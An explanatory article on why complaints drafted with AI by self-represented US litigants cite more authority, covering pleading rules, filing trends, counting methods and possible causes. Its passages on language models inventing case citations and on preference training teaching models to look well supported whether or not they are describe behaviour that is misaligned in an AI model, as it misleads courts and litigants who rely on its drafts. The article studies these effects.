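# Citation density in AI-assisted legal complaints, and what it says about drafting quality and false authority

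## Complaints, legal citations and suing without a lawyer

A complaint is the document that starts a civil lawsuit in the United States. The plaintiff, the person or organization bringing the suit, uses it to state the facts, the claims and the remedy sought. Lawyers write most federal complaints, but people may legally write their own. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, some people have used a language model (a program that generates text on request) to draft theirs.

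*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints by people without lawyers according to how closely the wording resembled AI prose. The AI-like complaints had a higher citation density, meaning more references to court decisions, statutes or regulations per 1,000 words, but courts dismissed them more often. These findings are compatible, because federal procedure gives little reason to expect legal citations to strengthen a complaint. Language models also invent some of the citations they write, a separate problem addressed in a growing number of court decisions.

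### What a complaint must contain

*Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the basic requirements for complaints in every federal trial court. Under Rule 8, a complaint must state why the court has jurisdiction (the power to hear the case), give "a short and plain statement of the claim", and demand relief. Each allegation must be "simple, concise, and direct". Rule 10 requires the claims to be set out in numbered paragraphs.

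A defendant can file a motion to dismiss a complaint under Rule 12(b)(6) for failure to state a claim. Because nobody has produced evidence at that point, the judge considers only the complaint, assumes that its factual allegations are true, and decides whether they would entitle the plaintiff to a remedy.

For about seventy years after 1938, courts applied this test generously. Under this approach, known as notice pleading, a complaint had to tell the other side what the dispute was about and not much more. The Supreme Court tightened the test in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), replacing the notice standard with a plausibility standard. Commentators were alarmed, as *Notice Pleading's Quiet Return* (2025) recounts, because they expected judges to dismiss claims before discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

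The Court set out the method in a part of the *Iqbal* opinion reprinted in *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement*. A judge can begin by setting aside every statement that is only a legal conclusion, including "threadbare recitals of the elements of a cause of action". The judge then takes the remaining facts as true and decides whether they support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable. The plaintiff must show "more than a sheer possibility" of liability, but does not have to show that it is probable.

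*Iqbal* shows how a complaint can fail for lack of specific facts. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim whom federal agents detained after the September 11 attacks, sued the attorney general and the FBI director, alleging that they had singled him out for harsh confinement because of his race, religion and national origin. The majority set aside the bare assertion of a discriminatory motive as a conclusion. That left the allegation that the FBI had detained thousands of Arab Muslim men. According to FindLaw's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal Case Summary*, the majority held that this did not plausibly suggest purposeful discrimination, because Arab Muslim men had carried out the attacks. Citing more precedents on discrimination would not have fixed the complaint, but alleging a specific order, meeting or remark might have.

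Judges disagree about how much the two decisions changed. Some courts have insisted that notice pleading survives, while others have said that the pleading standard is now higher, according to a U.S. Courts memo on the early case law. The disagreement is about how many facts a plaintiff needs to plead, so it has no bearing on how many authorities a complaint should cite.

### Why a complaint needs few citations

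The Supreme Court came close to saying so outright in *Johnson v. City of Shelby* (2014), a short unsigned opinion. Police officers in Shelby, Mississippi, alleged that the city's aldermen had fired them for exposing one alderman's criminal activities. They claimed that the firing violated their constitutional right to due process, but their complaint never mentioned 42 U.S.C. § 1983, the statute under which people sue state and local officials and cities for such violations. The trial court ruled against them for that omission, and the court of appeals agreed.

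The Supreme Court reversed without hearing argument. It held that federal pleading rules do not allow dismissal "for imperfect statement of the legal theory supporting the claim asserted". It added that *Twombly* and *Iqbal* were irrelevant because those cases concern the facts a complaint must contain, and the officers had stated their facts simply and directly.

In *Johnson*, the justices held that nothing was missing from the complaint, but they still told the lower court to let the officers add a citation to § 1983 "for clarification". Dorf on Law's *SCOTUS Per Curiam Procedure Decisions Raise (At Least) As Many Questions As They Settle* (2014) objects that plaintiffs ordinarily get a chance to amend when a complaint is defective, so offering one here fits poorly with the holding. That is a fair criticism of the opinion's logic. In practice, a careful lawyer names the statute behind each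 claim anyway, which takes one citation, and *Johnson* gives no reason to add case law.

Case law belongs in a brief, the written argument that a party files to support or oppose a motion. In briefs, the parties argue about what the law is, and the judge needs to know which earlier rulings might control the case. Under Rule 11, the person who signs a complaint vouches that its legal contentions have a basis in law, but the complaint need not state that basis.

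The courts' own templates for people without lawyers follow the same division of labor. The U.S. Courts' *Complaint for Violation of Civil Rights* (2016) includes the instruction "Do not cite any cases or statutes" in both the facts and relief sections, and the relief section adds "Make no legal arguments". The general-purpose template, the U.S. Courts' *Complaint for a Civil Case* (2016), bars legal arguments but not citations, and it has a section where plaintiffs relying on federal law list the statutes, treaties or constitutional provisions at issue.

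Local courts differ in how strictly they discourage legal citations in complaints. *Writing and Filing a Complaint* (2024), a packet from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for plaintiffs in San Francisco and the surrounding region, treats legal arguments and case law as unnecessary rather than forbidden. Judges sometimes enforce a stricter rule against them. In *Bluford v. United States* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, a prisoner filed 32 pages, including legal arguments, although the approved form is six pages long. The judge told him not to cite legal authority if he filed an amended complaint.

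### The parts of a citation

A legal citation is a compact address. The case citation *Harris v. Mills*, 572 F.3d 66, 72 (2d Cir. 2009) has seven parts:

| Part | In this example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Harris v. Mills* | The parties |
| Volume | 572 | The volume of the series that prints the decision |
| Reporter | F.3d | The series: the *Federal Reporter*, third series |
| First page | 66 | Where the decision begins |
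| Pincite | 72 | The page with the passage relied on |
| Court | 2d Cir. | The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which includes New York |
| Year | 2009 | When the court decided the case |

Writers leave out the parts of a citation that readers don't need. The Shelby decision is cited as 574 U.S. 10 (2014), which means volume 574, page 10 of the *United States Reports*, according to the government's record of *Johnson et al v. City of Shelby, Mississippi* (2014). The parentheses don't name a court because that series prints only Supreme Court decisions. There is no pincite because the citation is to the whole opinion.

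A statute citation is shorter. In 42 U.S.C. § 1983, the number 42 is the title, or subject division, of the United States Code, and 1983 is the section number, not a year. Citations to federal regulations follow the same pattern, with C.F.R. (*Code of Federal Regulations*) in place of U.S.C.

A case citation contains redundant information, which helps a skeptical reader check it. Anyone who opens volume 572 at page 66 should find *Harris v. Mills*, from the court and year cited. If a different case is there, the citation is wrong, either because of a typing error or because a person or program made it up. Even if the citation is correct, page 72 may not support the point.

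### People who sue without a lawyer

Page 72 of *Harris* supports the rule that courts must read the papers of self-represented, or *pro se*, litigants liberally. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York cited it for that duty in *Washington v. Tocco* (2023), and cited another Second Circuit decision, *Triestman v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2006), for the duty to look for the strongest claims the papers suggest. Under the same passage, a self-represented plaintiff must still satisfy Rule 8. A judge can therefore overlook clumsy prose or a misnamed legal theory, and can work out from the alleged facts which statute applies, but cannot supply missing facts.

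Americans have had a statutory right to represent themselves in federal court since 1789. Most who use it today probably do so more for financial reasons than on principle. Civil litigants have no general right to a lawyer, and *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026) cites a Legal Services Corporation figure that 92% of low-income Americans' substantial civil legal needs go unmet. Others can pay but can't find a lawyer to take their case. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, told Law360 Pulse that he had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations before he and his son used AI to draft discrimination suits against four universities (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

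A self-represented plaintiff can start from a court's printed template (a form complaint) or draft freely (a non-form complaint). The templates are optional in many courts, and the judiciary's page for its civil rights template, *Complaint for Violation of Civil Rights (Non-Prisoner)*, carries a notice that following a form does not guarantee a sufficient complaint. The distinction between form and non-form complaints matters when counting citations because the civil rights template itself contains one full case citation and three full citations to § 1983. A plaintiff who follows every instruction, including the one against citing cases and statutes in the statement of facts, can still file a complaint with four citations.

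Cohen-Sasson also distinguished form from non-form complaints because signs of AI should show up more clearly in non-form ones. Free drafting leaves room to paste in a whole AI-written document, while template language dilutes the traces of AI. Form complaints can still contain AI text. Colbert, who worked at a Minneapolis firm that defends such suits, describes self-represented plaintiffs filling existing templates with AI-generated passages.

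### The growth in self-represented suits

The share of federal civil cases in which people represented themselves held steady at around 11% for two decades. Two studies from 2026 show that it has since changed.

Cohen-Sasson analyzed about 2.8 million civil filings from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of the cases filed before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% of those filed after it. Their average quarterly filings rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while cases brought by lawyers fell from 31,654 to 30,637. Before the release, the self-represented share was rising by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Afterwards it rose by about three points a year, with no immediate jump, and reached 22.30% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

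Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, report that the share of self-represented cases was about 11% from fiscal 2005 to 2022 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of these cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022, then rose to 27,370, 31,478 and 41,490 in the next three years. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers. The number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell slightly.

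The two headline figures, 16.94% and 16.8%, are close by coincidence. Cohen-Sasson's is an average over almost three years and counts only plaintiffs. Shah and Levy's covers a single year, includes defendants, and comes from the courts' published annual tables. Their appendix also uses the case-level federal database that Cohen-Sasson used, where the share rises from about 14% before AI to 19.9% in fiscal 2025. Cohen-Sasson's figure for the last four quarters is 19.59%. The results therefore agree fairly well on comparable data, but they don't independently confirm each other because they come from the same database.

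They also broadly agree on where self-representation has grown. Shah and Levy grouped case types by how common self-representation was before 2022. The self-represented share rose sharply in the group where it had been common, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and barely changed in the group that includes patents and product liability. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the share rose from 28.16% to 35.60% in civil rights cases and stayed flat in intellectual property cases.

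### Why neither study shows that AI caused it

These findings are consistent with the idea that AI brought more people to court by making complaints easier to write, but neither study proves it, as both acknowledge. Shah and Levy explain that everyone with an internet connection got the tools at the same time, so the only comparison available is with plaintiffs who filed before then. Cohen-Sasson found that the rise persisted after adjusting for district and case type, with or without a control for the pandemic. That rules out some other explanations, but not other changes after 2022.

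Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that rising consumer debt and defaults could be one reason for the increase in self-represented filings, because money trouble can lead to lawsuits. Self-represented federal filings also grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession and before chatbots could have been a cause. That effect seems too small to explain the whole recent increase, since the fiscal 2025 count was 79% above its long-run average, but debt could account for part of it.

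AI-like text in complaints also does not show that AI caused the lawsuits, because some of those plaintiffs would have sued anyway and only used AI to write the complaint. Tashea asks whether AI is producing lawsuits "that otherwise would not have come to court", and says nobody has answered that question.

The clearest sign of AI use comes from Vermont, where self-represented filings rose from roughly 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new cases asked a judge to order the immigration agency to decide a delayed application. Shah and Levy traced them to online communities that shared instructions for filing there, and one widely read guide began by telling applicants to have Microsoft's Copilot write the petition. But the applicants also had long delays to complain about, a court known for its speed, and each other's advice, which may also help explain the increase. Vermont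 is also too small to explain the national trend, since excluding it lowers the self-represented share for that year only from 17.09% to 16.61%. There is no similar evidence for the rest of the country, and Cohen-Sasson did not survey the plaintiffs about whether they had used AI.

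## Why language models write citation-heavy complaints

A complaint drafted with a chatbot could contain more citations than it needs for several reasons, ranging from the model's training text to the plaintiff's editing. Researchers have measured parts of this process, but nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of citation counts in complaints drafted from the same facts with and without a model. The closest evidence is an experiment on how many cases successive ChatGPT models cite.

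### The 92-prompt experiment

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight ChatGPT models on the same 92 requests for legal documents. The researchers wrote these requests by collecting real court filings that contained AI-fabricated citations and working backwards to prompts that could have produced them. The models were two versions of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, dating from late 2023 to November 2025. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so self-represented plaintiffs are likely to have used them. The answers contained over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one.

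Newer models wrote more citations per document. The paper plots each model's average on a scale from 0 to 24 but doesn't give the values. If each model answered each prompt once, there were 736 documents, and the 8,000 citations average about 11 per document. Since every model got the same prompts, the increase must come from the models.

The models' choice of cases also changed. Liu and colleagues looked at how often each cited case had itself been cited, a rough measure of how well known it is. The median was over 500 for GPT-3.5, which mostly named landmark decisions, and as low as 105 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o models drew on the most diverse set of cases, so the shift toward lesser-known cases did not continue steadily with the later GPT-5 models. Liu and colleagues note that lesser-known cases may fit an argument better but are harder to check. This difficulty matters because GPT-5.1 also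 fabricated a larger share of its citations than the best GPT-4o version.

The experiment provides less evidence about complaints than it first appears to. Both prompts printed in the paper are for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation, which is a legal argument and so closer to a brief than to a complaint. Both also include the instruction "Cite relevant cases to support the objection." The researchers counted citations per document, not per 1,000 words, so if newer models also wrote longer documents, citation density may have risen less than the count, or not at all. They excluded statutes from the count and had no human drafts for comparison.

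The experiment also did not test any 2026 model as a drafter. Liu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, released that year, only as a citation checker. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), an October paper on AI and missing legal authority, still relies on their results for how newer ChatGPT models behave.

### Training text full of citations

A language model first learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Much of the American legal writing available for training consists of court opinions and briefs, where a citation follows nearly every statement of law. A model trained on them would learn to write legal prose the same way. This explanation is plausible but conjectural, since OpenAI has not published which legal texts it trained its models on, and nobody has retrained a model without the briefs to see what changes.

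The citation density of the source material is easier to establish. To build a separate test, Liu and colleagues downloaded 323 federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and extracted 27,949 distinct citations, or about 87 per brief. The longest brief had more than 30,000 words and over 1,000 citations, or roughly 33 per 1,000 words. That is about eight times Cohen-Sasson's median for non-form complaints filed before ChatGPT. This brief is an extreme case, but even a slight shift toward its style would be noticeable in a complaint.

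*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* describes a test in which models suggested references for citations in machine-learning papers. Their choices closely resembled the human ones but favored highly cited papers more strongly. Models therefore seem to pick up citing habits from human writing, and GPT-3.5's tendency to cite landmark cases fits this pattern. However, the test examined which sources models choose, not how many they add.

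### Treating a complaint as a brief

Training on briefs does harm only if models blend briefs with complaints, which lawyers keep separate. A model may blend them when asked for "a legal document" about a dispute. This is also conjecture, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Part of the reason is how developers define good legal writing. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for AI assistance with briefs, tests whether models can find a missing case citation, which is a sensible test for briefs. *LegalMidm* (2026), which describes a language model for Korean law, applies a similar standard to complaints. Its grading instructions award one to ten points for "legal foundation", based on whether the draft identifies causes of action, cites statutes or relies on relevant provisions. A draft could score well without citing any cases, and Korean courts have their own pleading rules. Still, a developer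 who selects models on a scale like this rewards citation to some degree without penalizing excess.

Other evidence suggests that models don't always overload a complaint. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) summarizes a study by Martin and colleagues, who had GPT models draft complaints for cryptocurrency securities class actions. The drafts were nearly as convincing as the lawyers' versions, but more concise and less detailed. A shorter complaint can still have a high citation density. If a model writes half as much about the facts but cites the same five statutes, the density goes up. A chatbot has only the case facts its user provides, so a lack of facts may explain part of the high density.

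### Preference training

After the first stage of training, developers typically ask raters which of two answers is better and train the model to produce more of what they prefer. If raters favor answers that look well supported, the model will learn to make its answers look that way, whether or not they are. Several studies have examined this preference, but not its effect on complaints.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks on a public website where users asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for one. The study fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the odds that one answer beats another and can include features of the answers, such as length. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, meaning that answers with more citations tended to win. On the study's normalized scale,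 a one-unit advantage in citations would turn an even contest into roughly 55 to 45.

The users did not seem to care much whether the citations supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each cited web page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways. They also found that models that reason before answering cited fewer sources than comparable models that don't, yet generally won more votes.

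*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence that citations themselves change people's reactions. In the experiment, participants saw chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. They trusted answers more when citations were present, even random ones. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

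Experts are less easily swayed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (2025), which had researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, reports a much weaker preference for citation-rich answers than Search Arena does, and a clear preference for citations that match the claim. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of those votes, adjusting for length and content. A one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's citation count relative to its rival's was associated with a 3.5-percentage-point lower chance of winning, although drawing on a wider range of sources helped slightly. But expertise can't be the whole explanation, because voters in the literature-review comparisons described in *OmniScientist* (2025) consistently favored answers with more citations over more selective ones.

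Developers also use language models to judge answers, but Hou and colleagues' tests of four such models don't suggest a general preference for more citations. Skywork, the only one built specifically to score answers for training, was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation of extra citations. Two of the others showed no significant effect.

The effect of preference training on how many citations a model writes therefore depends on who rates its answers. Self-represented plaintiffs are more like the Search Arena voters than the scientists, and the same may be true of many people whose ratings shape general-purpose chatbots. However, none of these studies used legal documents, and most of the citations in them were to web pages or scientific papers.

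### What users ask for and what they leave in

Plaintiffs may simply ask for citations. Someone who believes that a judge wants legal authority will probably ask for "legal support" or "relevant case law", and a model that follows instructions will provide it. Liu and colleagues' prompts show what such requests might look like, but the researchers reconstructed them and did not record what plaintiffs typed. No one has measured how often plaintiffs ask for citations or how many citations the request adds.

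The plaintiff's last chance to remove a citation is when reading the draft before filing. A lawyer can see that a paragraph on the pleading standard is useless in a complaint and delete it, but a newcomer may not know that, and Ding and colleagues' results suggest that the citations will make the draft seem more trustworthy. Cohen-Sasson's data fit this account. Among non-form complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, 79.4% of the AI-flagged ones came from plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2% of the others. Some of those plaintiffs may have sued elsewhere before, and the data do not show what anyone edited. It is a reasonable but untested guess that inexperienced users leave in surplus citations.

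### Do AI users bring different cases?

In all of these explanations, the model or its user adds unnecessary citations. Alternatively, people who use AI may bring cases that call for more citations. Someone suing an employer under three federal statutes needs to cite all three, while someone alleging one unlawful arrest may need only § 1983. If people with multi-statute claims are more likely to use a chatbot, AI-flagged complaints would have a higher citation density even if the chatbot added no unnecessary citations.

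Cohen-Sasson found higher citation density within both civil rights cases and "other statutory" cases, so a shift from one category to the other can't explain the difference. But both categories are broad, and the number of statutes a plaintiff needs varies widely within each. Cohen-Sasson proposes that models add formal polish without improving the underlying case, and that easier drafting changes which cases people file. He acknowledges that his study can't distinguish between these explanations.

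The explanations can also overlap. A chatbot might suggest two claims that the plaintiff hadn't thought of, each with its own statute. The complaint would then need more citations, but only because of the chatbot's suggestions.

Splitting Cohen-Sasson's count by type of source would be an easy way to help test the rival explanation. That explanation becomes more credible if the extra citations are mostly to statutes, and much less credible if they are mostly to court decisions, because hardly any complaint needs case law, whatever its subject. The 92-prompt experiment gives some reason to expect court decisions, since the newer models cited more of them, although its prompts appear to have asked for them.

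### A controlled test

A proper answer requires giving different drafters the same facts. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz showed that this is practical in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, timed them and graded their work blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that summarized the trial, the 60 students each did four tasks, one of which was drafting a complaint for a fictional client alleging malicious prosecution and interference with a business relationship. If those drafts survive, a researcher could count their citations in an afternoon.

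Law students know what a complaint is for, however, so a test aimed at self-represented plaintiffs would need people without legal training. Researchers could give them a written account of a dispute and compare drafts in several ways:

| Comparison | Kept the same | What a difference in citations would show |
|---|---|---|
| People drafting alone and people drafting with a model | Facts | Using a model changes the count, whatever kind of case it is |
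| A neutral prompt and one asking for legal support | Facts, model | The effect of the request |
| A neutral prompt and one explaining that complaints don't need case law | Facts, model | Whether the model was treating the complaint as a brief |
| A model before and after preference training | Facts, prompt | The effect of that training |
| The model's draft and the version the person would file | Facts, model, prompt | How much people cut or add |

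Researchers would need to count court decisions and statutes separately, and record the number of claims and the length of each draft. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of an extra claim, or of a short account of the facts, for a habit of over-citing. Comparing a model before and after preference training would require a developer's cooperation or a model published in both versions. A model not yet trained to follow instructions may also need the opening lines of a complaint to continue, instead of a request.

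The first comparison is the most important test of the rival explanation. If people with and without a model wrote equally dense complaints from identical facts, the difference between real complaints would probably come from the cases or the people behind them. If the people using a model still cited more, the other four comparisons would help explain why.

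## How citation density is counted

To compare complaints, or drafts from an experiment, a researcher needs a rule for counting citations. The formula for citation density is simple:

density = 1,000 × citations ÷ words

A 3,000-word complaint with 12 citations has a density of 4 citations per 1,000 words. Dividing by length matters because a long complaint has more room for citations than a short one, whoever drafted it.

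Deciding what counts as a citation is the harder part. Cohen-Sasson counted references to case law, the United States Code and the Code of Federal Regulations. He pointed to a 2022 study of legal briefs by Tippett and colleagues as a precedent for treating citations as data. His paper doesn't name the software he used or give detailed counting rules, so anyone repeating the count would have to infer much of the procedure from how other researchers handle court documents.

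### From court file to clean text

The first step is to get the complaint from PACER, the federal courts' online system for case files. PACER charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 per document. The page fee rises to 12 cents in January, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Temporary Fee Increase Effective Jan. 1, 2027*. At the current price, buying all 12,842 complaints in Cohen-Sasson's text sample could cost up to about $38,500.

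He used CourtListener instead. Its RECAP archive holds free copies of PACER documents, many of them uploaded automatically when people with a browser extension open a file. These users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and legal researchers, so the archive underrepresents plaintiffs who represent themselves, as Shah and Levy point out. A sample of those plaintiffs' complaints drawn from the archive is not random.

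A case file can contain hundreds of documents, so the researcher also needs a way to pick out the complaint. Shah and Levy, who used the same archive, took the first document filed under entry 1 of the docket (the court's numbered list of filings). They kept it only if its description matched "complaint" or "petition" and it had at least 500 characters of text. Cohen-Sasson reports only that he applied "text preparation and length filters".

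Next, the complaint has to be converted to searchable text. Many self-represented plaintiffs file on paper because courts restrict their access to electronic filing. In a survey of local rules for the Federal Judicial Center, Reagan (2025) found that 29 of the 94 district courts generally prohibit them from filing electronically and another 54 let them ask for permission. The clerk's office scans paper complaints, as the filing procedures in Justia's *Test Case v. FNU Doe, et al* provide. Reagan, Giffin and Germano (2022) report in *Federal Courts' Electronic Filing by Pro Se Litigants* that many courts also accept filings by email or upload.

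Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns a scanned page, which is only an image, into text by estimating which letter each group of pixels represents. In 2016, Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, had about a million PACER files that contained only images, according to its *Extracting Text from Our Collection of PACER Documents*. It now runs the OCR program Tesseract on documents that need it and marks which ones those were (*PACER Data APIs*), so researchers can analyze scanned and born-digital complaints separately.

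The researcher then removes text that isn't part of the drafting, including the caption (the heading with the court, the parties and the case number), the header PACER stamps on the document, and any exhibits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lets plaintiffs attach exhibits to the end of a complaint. A 20-page employment contract would add thousands of words and perhaps no citations, which would lower the density. An earlier court ruling would probably raise it. Exhibits may be a bigger problem in paper filings, since a clerk can scan the complaint and its exhibits into one file, while electronic filers can upload each exhibit separately.

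### How software finds citations

Counting the citations in 12,842 complaints by hand is impractical. The best-documented free tool for automating the count is eyecite, which Free Law Project developed with Harvard's Caselaw Access Project and uses on millions of documents. Cohen-Sasson doesn't say whether he used eyecite, but it shows how the counting can work.

According to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, eyecite finds citations by applying a long list of regular expressions, which are formulas that describe patterns in text. The basic formula for a case is a number, the abbreviation of a known reporter, and another number, such as "572 F.3d 66" in *Harris v. Mills*, 572 F.3d 66, 72 (2d Cir. 2009). The reporter abbreviations come from a database built from more than 55 million existing citations.

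The program works in stages:

1. It cleans the text if asked, for example by collapsing extra spaces and deleting runs of underscores, a common error in text from PDFs.
2. It marks every string that fits a pattern, along with signposts such as "v." and "Id."
3. It reads the words around each match to find the case name, pincite, court and year.
4. It labels each citation by type, such as a full case citation, a statute or a short form.
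5. It can then group the citations that refer to the same source.

A researcher can use the labels to filter citations by type. To follow Cohen-Sasson's definition, one could keep the case citations and only those statute and regulation citations abbreviated U.S.C. or C.F.R.

Pattern matching misses any citation in a format that is not on the list. A second program may miss the same citations. LexNLP, another citation extractor, relies heavily on the same reporter database, according to its developer, LexPredict.

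The method also counts a fabricated citation the same as a real one, because both have the same form. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the separate lookup needed to confirm that a case exists.

### A 200-word example

Here is an invented passage from a complaint by a plaintiff without a lawyer:

> On March 4, 2025, at about 9:15 p.m., I was walking home along Mill Street in Yonkers when Officer Dana Reed stopped her patrol car beside me and told me to put my hands on the hood. I asked why, and she did not answer. She searched my coat and my bag, found nothing, handcuffed me and drove me to the station, where I sat in a cell for eleven hours. Nobody charged me with anything. The cuffs cut both my wrists, and I missed a shift at work the next morning. My supervisor gave that shift to someone else and has not offered me another since. Officer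 Reed violated my rights under the Fourth Amendment, and I sue her under 42 U.S.C. § 1983. I also served a notice of claim on the city on April 22, 2025, as N.Y. Gen. Mun. Law § 50-e requires. I have no lawyer, so the Court must read my complaint liberally. Harris v. Mills, 572 F.3d 66, 72 (2d Cir. 2009). I understand that it must still state a plausible claim. Id. I ask the Court to award me damages for my injuries, my lost wages and the eleven hours in a cell.

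The passage has 200 words if words are split at spaces. It refers to legal authority five times: a constitutional amendment, a federal statute, a state statute, a case, and "Id.", short for the Latin *idem* ("the same"), which refers back to *Harris*. The citation density depends on which of these references are counted.

| What counts | Citations | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Full citations to cases and the U.S. Code | 2 | 10 |
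| The same, plus "Id." | 3 | 15 |
| Every reference to legal authority | 5 | 25 |

Cohen-Sasson's categories most naturally give 2 citations and a density of 10. But his definition lists kinds of source, not forms of reference, so someone could fairly count "Id." as another reference to case law and get a density of 15. Eyecite's unfiltered output would probably give a density of 20, because its documentation lists state statutes and "Id." among the citations it recognizes, but not constitutional provisions.

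Each of these totals is valid, but a density of 10 in one study and 25 in another could describe identical complaints. Comparing figures across studies is therefore risky unless the studies use the same counting rules.

### From single complaints to medians

Cohen-Sasson calculated a density for each complaint, then compared the median of each group, the value with half the complaints above it and half below. A few extreme documents can distort an average more than a median. For example, three complaints with densities of 3, 5 and 40 have an average of 16 but a median of 5. He cut off his chart at 15 citations per 1,000 words to keep it readable, but included the higher values in his statistics.

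Another approach is to divide a group's total citations by its total words, which gives a 60-page complaint far more weight than a two-page one. The median gives every complaint equal weight, which makes more sense for studying how a typical plaintiff's complaint reads. But it also gives full weight to very short complaints, whose densities are erratic.

### Choices that move the result

Citation density depends on whether repeated citations are counted. A plaintiff who brings five claims under § 1983 may cite it at the start of each one, which gives five citations if every appearance is counted and one if each source is counted once. The difference could matter for AI drafts if chatbots tend to put the statute in the heading of every claim, but Cohen-Sasson doesn't report how many of his citations were repeats. Some long filings also have a table of authorities at the front, which lists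 every source again. Liu and colleagues left out the table-of-contents sections when they prepared appellate briefs for their own tests.

Legal writers usually cite a case in full once and then use short forms. For example, *Miranda v. Arizona* may later appear as "Miranda v. Arizona, supra" or just "id., at 508" (Free Law Project, 2025). If only full citations count, a writer who follows this convention scores lower than one who repeats the full citation every time. Some of the gap between AI-flagged and other complaints could therefore come from citation style rather than heavier use of authority.

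Cohen-Sasson's categories cover state court decisions, as case law, but not state statutes. Plaintiffs can often add state claims to a federal lawsuit, and those claims may rest entirely on state statutes. The categories also leave out the Constitution, which is odd for civil rights cases. The police officers in *Johnson v. City of Shelby* invoked their right to due process without citing § 1983, and that reference would not have been counted under this definition.

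In a string citation, a writer supports one sentence with several cases separated by semicolons. A string of four cases counts as four citations, although they make a single point. Parallel citations, which list the same opinion in different reporters, can also raise the count. For *Johnson v. City of Shelby*, 574 U.S. 10, 135 S. Ct. 346 (2014), a program that counts each reporter reference would record two citations to one case.

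The U.S. Courts template for civil rights complaints has a citation density of about 3.3 even when blank, because its roughly 1,200 words of pre-printed text include four full citations. It also mentions § 1983 or the *Bivens* case by name another nine times, and counting those mentions would raise the blank form's density to nearly 11. The density stays high unless the plaintiff adds a long factual statement. Local versions can have the same effect. For example, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Pro Se Civil Rights Complaint (unrelated to imprisonment)* reprints the *Bivens* citation and the reference to § 1983.

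Cohen-Sasson dealt with much of this problem by analyzing form and non-form complaints separately. But plaintiffs can attach extra pages at several points in the template, so some complaints are part form and part free drafting. He doesn't say in the paper which group he put those in.

Scanning errors can lower the measured citation density. OCR software can read the section sign in "§ 1983" as a 5 or an S, or "F.3d" as "F.3cl". The citation may then go uncounted, while the words around it still count toward the length. Eyecite lets researchers write looser patterns that tolerate such mistakes, but these may also match text that isn't a citation.

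Citation density is unstable in very short complaints. Shah and Levy's minimum length is 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. In a complaint that short, one citation changes the density by 12.5 per 1,000 words, compared with 0.5 in a 2,000-word complaint. A higher minimum makes the results more stable but excludes the people who wrote the least. Cohen-Sasson used a length filter without stating the cutoff.

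The paper separates out the forms but does not explain how it handled most of these choices. The comparison between groups may still be valid. If the software missed a tenth of the citations in every complaint, both medians would fall by a tenth and the percentage gap would stay the same.

Errors that vary with AI use are more worrying. A chatbot's draft is typed and usually easy for a computer to read, even after printing and scanning, but some people without lawyers write their complaints by hand. If the software missed more citations in handwritten complaints, AI-flagged complaints would look denser relative to the others than they really are. CourtListener's record of which documents needed OCR would allow a partial check. It would be better to count the citations by hand in, say, 100 flagged and 100 unflagged complaints and report the software's error rate for each group.

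### Other ways to count

Complaints with the same accurately counted citation density can still differ greatly. For example, two invented complaints each have 2,000 words, eight pages and ten citations. Complaint A brings four claims, citing § 1983 eight times and two other federal statutes once each. Complaint B brings one claim, citing § 1983 once and nine different court decisions once each.

| Measure | Complaint A | Complaint B |
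|---|---|---|
| Citations per 1,000 words | 5 | 5 |
| Distinct authorities per 1,000 words | 1.5 | 5 |
| Case citations per 1,000 words | 0 | 4.5 |
| Citations per page | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Citations per claim | 2.5 | 10 |

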